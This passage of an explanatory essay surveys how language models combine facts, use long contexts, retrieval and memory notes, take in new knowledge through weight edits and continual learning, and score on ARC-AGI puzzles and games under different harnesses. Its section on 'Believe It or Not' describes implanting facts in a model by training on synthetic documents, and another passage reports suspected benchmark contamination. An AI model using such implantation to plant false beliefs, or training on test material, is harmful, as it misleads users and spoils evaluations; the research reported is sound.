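Other experiments seem to contradict all these failures. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and an unknown city identified by a code name. The model could still name the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without a chain of thought or any examples in the prompt. Other models learned whether a coin was biased from the results of individual flips, and others, trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x), could write a definition of f.

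For safety reasons, the researchers wanted to know whether a model could still piece together a dangerous fact from hints elsewhere in its training data if a developer removed the fact itself. Their results suggest it could, though not reliably, and smaller models had more trouble with complicated structures.

A model can work out from scattered distances that a city is Paris, but not that Russ's wife was born in Showing. The most likely reason is that the model combines the distances during training, before anyone asks about the city. All the distances are about one thing, the city with the code name. Training on each document adjusts the weights a little, and the adjustments add up to a representation of the city that fits every distance. Paris fits, and the model already represents it well. When someone asks, the model needs only one lookup.

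In the Russ and Hay example, by contrast, nothing in training pushes the model to connect Russ with Showing, because it can predict both sentences perfectly without doing so. It has to make the connection when it is asked the question, using the result of one lookup to do the next.

Ma and colleagues describe a case in between. A model that learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, may infer that Mike speaks Japanese. The training data contains an example of the inference, so the model only has to extend it to a new person. They prove that, in their one-layer model, this is mathematically the same problem as reversing a fact with the help of sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice."

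The Paris result is partly encouraging for contextual understanding. Simon wants new facts to become part of a connected whole as the system learns them, and something like that happens here during ordinary training. But it happens when the hints all point to a single thing, which isn't true of most useful combinations, such as a neighbour's habits and a flight time.

### Connections nobody asked for

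All the questions so far specify where to start and what to look for. For example, "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" contains the song and both relations. A scientist who connects two fields usually has no such question to work from.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, why language models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised a large part of what people have written down. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for instance, that two findings in medicine together pointed to a cure.

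The experiments suggest a partial answer. Without a chain of thought, models combine facts best when those facts have appeared together, or at least when other text has already combined them. Balesni and colleagues remark that people had already recognised these facts as related. The kind of discovery Patel has in mind combines facts that nobody has put in the same document, and models do worst with such facts. A chain of thought gets round this, but something has to prompt the model to write down the first fact and then the second, which may never happen if no question points to either.

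The writer Gwern Branwen proposed a remedy in his 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*. People's minds wander when idle, which occasionally produces an idea, but a language model computes nothing between requests. Gwern suggested running a background program that picks two concepts at random from the model's memory and has the model look for an interesting connection between them. A second model would judge the result, and anything worthwhile would go back into the memory for later use. Dietrich and Fields had much the same aim when they proposed comparing a problem with beliefs that barely resemble it.

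A million concepts make about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them yield nothing useful. Gwern accepts this waste as necessary for novelty. A good system would presumably not choose its pairs entirely at random, but it would then need a way to judge which ones are promising, which is the problem of relevance again.

Judging may be the harder part. Gemini followed a small version of the same procedure when it searched for the free-diver, proposing candidates and checking each one. It often failed at the checking, although it only had to recall a sentence from its training. Deciding whether a connection between two fields is new, true and worthwhile is far more difficult. The idea looks most practical where something outside the model can do the checking, as in mathematics, where a program can verify a formal proof.

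Patel was talking about the models of 2023. Laboratories have since credited their models with discoveries, so "not a single one" is no longer a fair summary. For a discovery to answer him, people outside the laboratory have to confirm that it is correct and previously unpublished. It also matters who chose the facts. If a researcher suspected a connection and asked the model to work it out, the model has answered something like a very hard two-hop question. That can be valuable, but Patel was asking about suspecting the connection in the first place, and only a record of the work, including the prompts, would show whether the model did that.

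## Taking in new knowledge after training

A man at his desk who gets a message from his garage learns that his car isn't at home, and he should still know it tomorrow. A language model can get such a fact in three ways. A user or a program can put text stating the fact in the context window, a program can keep that text in an outside store and fetch it later, or a developer can change the weights so that the model knows the fact without seeing any text. These methods differ in how long the knowledge lasts and how well the model connects it with the rest of what it knows.

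### Text in the context window

Text in the context window affects the answer through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. Roughly, the value is the information a token can pass on, the key describes that information, and the query describes what information would help at this point in the text.

To update token i, the model compares its query with the key of each token j up to and including i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product), which gives a high number when the query and key match. It then turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

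a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ

Here d is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the numbers from getting too large. The sums run over token i and every token before it.

Suppose the context window contains the garage's message and, many pages later, a question about how the man can get to the airport. In a well-trained model, some tokens in the question have queries that match the keys of "car" and "garage", so information about the repair reaches the answer. The model's permanent weights don't change.

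Attention weights add up to 1, so in a longer text a relevant token shares that total with more tokens. Suppose its score, after the division by √d, is 10 higher than every other token's. It gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, but only 2% among a million. This is only an illustration, because real models compute attention many times in parallel at each layer and can learn to produce larger gaps. Still, it suggests that length should do the most harm when the match between question and fact is weak.

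### Finding a fact that shares no words with the question

Early tests of long contexts hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked about it. The question usually repeated words from the needle, which made it easier to find. At first, researchers worried mainly about where in the text the information appeared. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in "Lost in the Middle" that models made less use of a passage in the middle of the input than of one at the beginning or end.

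*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the shared words between the question and the text. In one example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts but 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores.

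This is close to what Simon means by context, since the model has to interpret a new sentence using something it already knows. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to a million characters (about 200,000 tokens). One of its needles is "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. The model has to know already that Brandade is a fish dish, because that isn't in the text. The table shows how many of 16 such questions each of four models got right when told to return only the answer.

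| Length in characters | 10,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Length hardly affects GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash makes mistakes at every length, including the shortest, so length can't be its main problem. When asked who cannot eat fish-based meals, it was right every time, even at a million characters. It could evidently find the sentence about Stuart, but it sometimes failed to connect that sentence with Brandade. GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, does get worse with length. Each of the 16 questions uses one of four needles, so small differences mean little.

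Reasoning helps here, as it did with two-hop questions. On questions like the one about Brandade, accuracy was on average 27 percentage points higher when Banerjee and colleagues let the models reason briefly first than when the models had to give the answer along with its supporting lines.

The researchers also added sentences to the text that contradict common knowledge, such as one saying that black coffee contains milk, and told the models to answer only from the text. Average accuracy fell from 76% to 69%. So models can usually follow the text in their context window when it conflicts with what they learned in training, which they must do to take in news.

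Small models are much worse at using information in long contexts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights, scores 30.6% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens and 4.0% with 32,000. The paper's method adjusts how the model encodes token positions based on the question. It raised the 32,000-token score of a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.2% to 29.1%, but that of Qwen3-4B only to 8.3%.

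### Longer texts and harder tasks

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The basic tasks were finding particular items, adding up scattered information and tracing connections in a network. Each model's scores were averaged over a range of input lengths, with wider intervals in that range given more weight, so lengths above 128,000 tokens account for nearly nine tenths of each score in the right-hand column below.

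| Score on the basic tasks | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 8,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 |

If a text was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle, so some models lost points for text they never received. This fairly measures what a user would get, but it doesn't distinguish a short window from poor use of a long one.

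Abilities declined at very different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding items fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range was extended to a million tokens, but its score for learning a classification from labelled examples in the window was 98.3 over the whole range. This is probably because many examples point to the same classification, so missing some of them does little harm, whereas finding an item can depend on a single sentence.

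*LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of something that changes throughout a long text, and whether they can learn patterns from many observations. With 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models got nearly everything right on ordinary recall tests, but on three of the tracking tasks they were often no better than simple baseline strategies, and sometimes worse. Many also barely beat the baselines at learning patterns, especially when they had to forecast.

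This seems to conflict with the high classification scores in *ATLAS*. The tasks probably differ in how the model has to use the examples. It can classify a new case by finding similar labelled ones, but to work out where the car is after 40 trips, it has to apply every change in order, and missing one can make the answer wrong.

The same weakness matters for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70% of tasks when the description of the environment was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%, but accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew.

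### Fetching text from an outside store

A company's documents or a user's past conversations may not fit in any window. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, which works like this:

1. A program splits the documents into short passages.
2. A separate neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. When a question comes in, the same network turns it into an embedding q.
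4. The program scores each passage p by its cosine similarity, cos(q, p) = q · p / (|q| |p|), which is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction.
5. It puts the k passages with the highest scores in the context window, along with the question.
6. The language model answers.

Banerjee and colleagues ran "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" through the first five steps. They embedded each line of the book separately, about 5,700 lines in the longest version. For the direct question about fish-based meals, the program had to fetch 96 lines to include the needle in every version of the test. For questions like the one about Brandade, they also planted a second sentence that stated the linking fact. To find both sentences, the program had to fetch 890 lines, almost a sixth of the text, whereas typical systems fetch five or ten passages.

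The sentence about Stuart is presumably the one that ranked so low, because it shares no words with the question and isn't about food. Many irrelevant lines about meals or about what characters can't do would look more similar to the question. Changing "that he has been vegan" to "being vegan" in the needle raised the similarity slightly for most character names, though it doesn't change who can eat Brandade.

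Searching by matching words was worse still. Results were much better with a reranker, a language model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and then reorders the candidates. It always ranked the needle for the direct question first. For the harder questions, the program still needed the top 149 lines in one book of a million characters, compared with 920 without the reranker. But a reranker takes far more computation per passage, so systems normally run it only on passages that a quicker search has already found.

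*BRIGHT* (2024) is a test made up of searches where only reasoning shows that a document is relevant. It distinguishes these from searches that can succeed by matching keywords and from searches that need a match in meaning. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether boiled seawater is safe to drink. The useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, and it may not mention drinking.

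One remedy is to have a language model reason about the question before searching. It might write that Brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish, and then search for "vegan". This partly answers Fodor's question of where the search terms come from. It works when the question suggests a line of thought that leads to the right document. But when a man asks where he left his keys, nothing in the question suggests searching for messages from garages.

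A question may also need several passages at once. Banerjee and colleagues tested 50 questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages from the search contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those ten passages, and 86% when the researchers put the right articles in its context window along with 20 irrelevant ones. The comparison favours the context window, because the researchers had already made sure it contained the right articles.

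Splitting documents into passages also causes problems, because a passage may not show which document it came from. In a test on questions about research papers, the search found all the evidence for 43.5% of questions. Adding the paper's title to each passage before embedding it raised this to 61.0%.

The evidence is mixed on whether to put everything in the context window when it fits. In *UNREAL* (2026), a model did better on a set of long-document tasks when given selected passages than when given the full text. *UNREAL* also found that irrelevant passages returned by a search do more harm than randomly chosen ones, presumably because the retrieved ones look relevant. To choose passages, the model averages the attention keys of each passage and the attention queries of the question, then compares the two averages by dot product. This makes retrieval part of the model, so the network that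 has to use the text also determines which passages are relevant. That seems promising, since the same network has the knowledge of what Brandade is.

### Remembering from one session to the next

Chat assistants and agents use the same method to remember their users. A program saves notes or whole conversations after each session and fetches what seems relevant in the next one. For the man with the car, it would save "car at garage for repairs" today, then delete or replace the note when he picks the car up.

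*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a test of this called Memora. It consists of a simulated user's conversations with an assistant over many sessions, followed by questions. A correct answer must combine information from several sessions without relying on anything that later sessions have made out of date. An assistant fails if it remembers that the car went to the garage and was later collected, but still recommends a taxi. The researchers tested both language models that read the conversations directly and six memory programs that store and fetch information, so the two approaches can be compared.

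Most memory tests ask about the stored fact, so the question helps the system find it. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) gets closer to testing contextual understanding. The agent has to complete a task using software tools and infer from earlier sessions which remembered facts constrain that task. This is the car wash problem with the hidden constraint in the agent's memory. An assistant could also answer a question about the user's new address correctly and still send a parcel to the old one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes MERIT, a test that judges the agent's actions rather than its answers. In its hard tier, a fact changes and the agent has to act on the latest value.

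Memory can also change for reasons unrelated to the user. A company may replace the model that reads the notes, or move or clear the notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) proposes a test that makes such changes on purpose and measures how the agent's behaviour shifts.

Models can also retrieve too much. According to *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong essay, earlier models tended to bring up their notes where they didn't belong. In the essay's example, Claude ignores a note about apples when it is irrelevant, while the open model Kimi K2.5 "always finds a way to bring it up". This is one user's experience, but the error resembles the one on CORE-100, where models applied constraints that weren't there.

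### Changing the weights

The third route is to train the model further. A developer collects texts that contain the new knowledge and has the model predict them. A standard calculation then finds how the prediction error L would change with each weight w, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the model knows the fact and doesn't need to look it up.

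The same weights also store everything else the model knows. A step that makes "the car is at the garage" more likely can make many unrelated facts less likely, and nothing in the formula prevents this, because L measures only the error on the new texts. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a model getting worse on data or tasks it learned earlier when it is trained on new data. Developers can mix old data in with the new, but then every small update takes much more compute.

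Knowledge editing tries to change one fact and leave the rest alone. A model seems to store facts mostly in its MLPs, so suppose that one part of an MLP multiplies its input by a table of weights W. For a woman called Maria who lives in Toronto, the input is a list of numbers k that stands for Maria, and the output Wk carries information about her, including where she lives. If she moves to Lisbon, an editing program works out an output v that would make the model say "Lisbon". It then looks for a new table W′ such that

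W′k = v

while W′ gives nearly the same output as W for other inputs.

The edited model will say that Maria lives in Lisbon, but a person who heard the news would change other beliefs too. Maria now lives in Portugal, in Lisbon's time zone, and has different neighbours. The right answer about who they are is probably "I don't know". Her place of birth and her sister's address stay the same. Working out which beliefs should change and which should not is the frame problem again, as in the example of the robot's cup and spoon.

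*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether changing one fact in a model also changes the related facts that should change with it, and leaves others alone. The best-known editing methods often failed to update the related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better than any of them. These results are for the models and methods of 2023, but researchers were still looking for a solution in 2026, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

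The experiments on combining facts suggest why this is hard. Maria's time zone is a two-hop question, so the edited model may fail to work it out. If the model learned her old time zone directly from some text, that fact is stored separately and the edit doesn't change it. Because of the reversal curse, changing the output for "Maria" doesn't make the model name her when asked who has moved to Lisbon.

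### How deeply a model believes what it has learned

Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ask whether a model that repeats an implanted fact really believes it. They measure what they call belief depth in three ways:

- whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, such as a rough numerical estimate several logical steps away
- whether it sticks to the fact when someone challenges it or tells it to examine its own answer
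- whether its activations represent the fact in the same way as things it learned in its original training, which the researchers check with probes

By these measures, training on synthetic documents often implanted facts deeply, while prompting and directly editing the weights did not. A language model writes many documents consistent with the new fact, and the developer trains the target model on them. For Maria, the documents might include a letter from her new address, a colleague's complaint about scheduling calls with Portugal, and a party invitation from her new neighbours.

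The success fits the finding that models learn to combine facts mostly from texts that already combine them. The synthetic documents state some of the consequences of the new knowledge, so the model doesn't have to work out every one. This may make the method less of a solution than it looks, since somebody has to generate those consequences first. But the documents are unlikely to state the estimates that are several steps away from the new knowledge, so the model must be drawing at least some conclusions itself.

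The method's one clear limit was that implanted facts stayed brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and probes could tell them apart from genuine knowledge. A system that interprets new things in the light of what it knows should behave this way. A person who read a hundred articles claiming that water runs uphill would remember them without quite believing them. It is less clear whether the models resist false claims for good reasons or resist anything rare in their training data, which would also make them slow to accept a surprising truth.

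Slocum and colleagues had to generate a set of documents for every fact. This is practical for a few important facts, but not for everything an assistant hears in a day.

### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning means adding lasting knowledge or skill after training without losing what was there. One approach is to change as few weights as possible. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots, only a few of which are active for any given token. When the model is trained on a new fact, the method updates only the slots that are highly active for that fact but were rarely used on the original training data, so slots that serve many purposes stay unchanged.

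The researchers taught the model new facts by this method and by two standard ones, then retested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general knowledge questions. They scored its answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Method | What it changes | Fall in the old score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | small tables added alongside the weights | 71% |
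| Sparse memory fine-tuning | a few memory slots | 11% |

The model learned just as much about the new facts with the sparse method, so this is a large improvement. An 11% loss would still be serious if it happened with every batch of news, because less than a third of the original score would be left after ten batches (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31). The losses may not compound like this, and only a test with many batches would show whether they do. The method also requires a model with memory layers, which most models don't have.

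Self-distillation takes a different approach, and starts from the fact that models use new information best when it is in the window. The model acts as its own teacher. As the teacher, it sees some new material c along with a question x. As the student, it sees only the question. Training changes the student's weights from W to W′ until its answers y are about as likely as the teacher's:

p(y | x; W′) ≈ p(y | c, x; W)

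The student thus learns to respond as if the material were still in its window. This should cause less forgetting than training on the raw text, because the teacher's answers are already in the model's own style and reflect what it already knows, so the weights need to change less. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) presents this as a general method for continual learning. It can also help with contextual understanding. If the teacher works out Maria's new time zone while the news is in its window, the student can learn that conclusion along with the fact. But the student learns only the conclusions that the training questions bring out, so someone or something still has to come up with the right questions.

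### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

If a model could keep everything it ever learned on a job in its context window, or in notes it reliably consulted, it might never need its weights updated. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast.

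Patel's argument is about skill more than facts. He says an employee becomes valuable over months by noticing small failures and adjusting, often without being able to say what changed. He compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they were.

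Amodei disagrees. In February 2026 he said that he doubted continual learning was strictly necessary, and that leaving it out might even be one way to make AI systems safer. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his view that learning within the context window falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 working days, by which time most people would know a job well.

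Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year and reports that leading models are getting much better at using them. It also warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without progress in hardware and algorithms. With standard attention, a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so 15 million tokens need 225 times as many as one million. Designs that skip most of the comparisons need less computation, but they also need a way to select the relevant ones.

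*When Memories Get Good* argues, more modestly, that no breakthrough is needed because models are getting better at writing and using notes. On this view, ordinary memory files should become a useful form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. By contrast, the founders of Engram, which sells continual learning, said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the bottleneck is now understanding new and changing contexts, not raw intelligence. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and Anthropic has an interest in the view that its present methods are enough.

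Amodei's side has the better evidence on facts. Models combine facts in the context window far more reliably than facts in their weights. They also carried a changed fact over to related facts better when the change was stated in the window than when it was edited into the weights. GPT-5 could find a sentence about a vegan in a million characters of text and connect it with a fish dish.

For skill, the evidence so far supports Patel. A new employee learns mainly by following how a situation develops and picking up patterns from many observations, and these are the two things leading models do poorly in *LEAPS* at 512,000 tokens. A window thirty times as long won't help much if a model can't learn from the text already in it. Better training could change that, since nothing in the attention formula rules out such learning.

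Notes have a different weakness, because they help only if the system retrieves them, and retrieval matters most when the current situation doesn't resemble the note. When the man reaches for his keys tomorrow, he won't be thinking about garages, but the keys may be enough to remind him if the fact is in his brain. A program that searches notes by similarity might also find the fact, because keys and cars are related, but it would probably miss the note about the vegan guest when someone plans a menu with Brandade. A model doesn't need a separate search for knowledge in its weights, but it can still fail to use that knowledge, as happened with the car wash question.

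The two sides could settle much of this by experiment. Two copies of a model would do the same job for six months, both with a long context and notes, but one would also update its weights each night from the day's work. The experimenters would then compare how much each copy had improved, alongside a human beginner doing the same job, and check that the second copy hadn't forgotten anything it knew on the first day.

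## Applying knowledge in unfamiliar situations

The man on the island can reach the airport only by a boat that leaves with the tide, so he will miss his flight if he takes too long to learn how things work there. To test how quickly a language model can learn in an unfamiliar situation, researchers need situations unlike those in its training, which are hard to find when the training covers much of what people have written. They also need a measure that distinguishes quick learning from prior practice.

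### How training data can buy skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that AI tests had mostly measured skill at fixed tasks, which is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Such skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person because people have to learn it. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so anyone who plays it well can probably learn other things too. In the 1970s Allen Newell hoped that work on chess programs would lead to planning, learning and other general abilities, because people use these when they play, but programmers found shortcuts that needed none of them.

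Chollet describes two ways developers can give a program skill. They can build their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or they can train it on more data. His extreme example is a program that stores a huge table of video game situations, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move listed for it. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but the entries for one game would not help it play another.

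He therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The full version also gives more weight to tasks that people value, and averages over the different courses that training might take. Chollet measures the last three terms as amounts of information, relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

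- Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right. It is zero if training covers everything the test requires.
- Prior knowledge is the share that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system hasn't yet absorbed, added up over every step. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing ten times is charged for it ten times.

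Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that keeps both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. To prepare for unfamiliar cases, a system may have to keep information that it didn't need for the familiar ones. Chollet thinks this is why children are taught so much that has no bearing on any decision they have faced.

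Now suppose two systems on the island learn to predict when the boat leaves, and the shortest adequate program for doing so is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 bits of it, so their prior knowledge is 0.2. The departures they watch supply another 300 bits, which leaves a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both end up predicting equally well, with a skill of 1. System A takes in each departure the first time, so its experience is 0.3. System B has to watch the same departures repeatedly, so its experience adds up to 2.3.

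A: 1 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

B: 1 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2

They would get the same mark on a test of their predictions, but on Chollet's measure A is five times as intelligent at this task. The numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In practice, Chollet recommends that test designers state what prior knowledge a test requires and give every test-taker the same small amount of experience. Differences in skill should then reflect differences in efficiency.

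Chollet's formula fits awkwardly with Simon's definition of AGI. Prior knowledge is in the denominator, so a system that already understands tides gets less credit for catching the boat than one that has to work them out. Simon would count using that knowledge as the ability he is looking for. Chollet makes an exception for knowledge irrelevant to the task, where the only burden on a system is the effort of indexing and searching it. But Fodor thought this search was the hardest problem of all.

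*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, and says that others may be equally valid.

### Puzzles with a handful of examples

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, one from before a change and one from after it. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off.

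Chollet's ARC puzzles assume only what he calls Core Knowledge, basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that he considers close to innate in people. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles are kept private, which is meant to stop developers from getting a good score by having their systems practice.

In 2019 the human baseline was limited. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, which shows that the puzzles are solvable but not how well most people do. Chollet thought a typical person could solve most of them without training.

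He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 and assumes the same knowledge, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. For example, a key in one corner might show a blue shape with one hole and a red shape with two. The test-taker has to notice that the number of holes determines the colour, and then colour in grey shapes elsewhere. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

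The winner of a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress until they began to reason before answering, and models that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly in March 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

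The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from training on puzzles like those in the test, whether or not developers intended it. A model can make up new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, hardly any puzzle in the test is unfamiliar. The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC data files represent each colour by a number, and in its reasoning the model matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that training helped.

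### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win. One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to learn by trial and error how to move through it, how to deal with a guard, how the patrols behave and what ends a level.

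The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Luck shouldn't help much, because the designers aimed for random play to finish a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

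The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the system needs a, the score is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores only 1%. Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught. Thinking between moves costs nothing, so the test measures how much contact with the game a system needs, which corresponds roughly to experience in Chollet's formula.

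The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level at the first attempt. The average person does much worse than 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people failed to do this.

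When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On a single day in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What Astra could keep from one move to the next

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes a model its inputs, carries out its actions and manages its memory during a test. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, with different settings for how much it reasoned before answering. The table shows four of the six settings.

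| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra's visible replies stay in the context window for later moves, but its private chain of thought doesn't. According to OpenAI's account of the official harness in July, the oldest messages also dropped out once the record passed 175,000 characters. If Astra works out on its twelfth move that a patrol always turns round at the wall, it will have this conclusion on the thirteenth only if it wrote it in its visible reply or can work it out again.

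Patel's saxophone students, who each get written notes from the previous student, are in a similar position. Astra still scored 62.7%, largely because it wrote good notes. It invented a shorthand for the games, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, to record a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises the conversation when it gets too long instead of dropping the oldest part. OpenAI had already tried both features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Using them raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text.

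The bottom row of the table suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may account for most of that increase, but ARC Prize changed both features together, so its results can't separate their effects.

Another oddity in the same row is that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately reasons in its visible replies, which this harness keeps.

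Whichever feature matters more, Astra's weights and the games were the same in both harnesses, so most of the gap seems to come from how much of its earlier work Astra could still see. It used that work extremely well when it could keep it, but was less good at deciding what to write down. Neither harness changes the weights, so this is not continual learning, and Astra would start the same game from scratch the next day.

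OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness is also a less familiar setting for them. Outsiders can't see the retained reasoning, so they can't check what Astra carried over from one move to the next. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used roughly half as many tokens.

ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but it is stricter than the conditions for people, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would exclude harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer.

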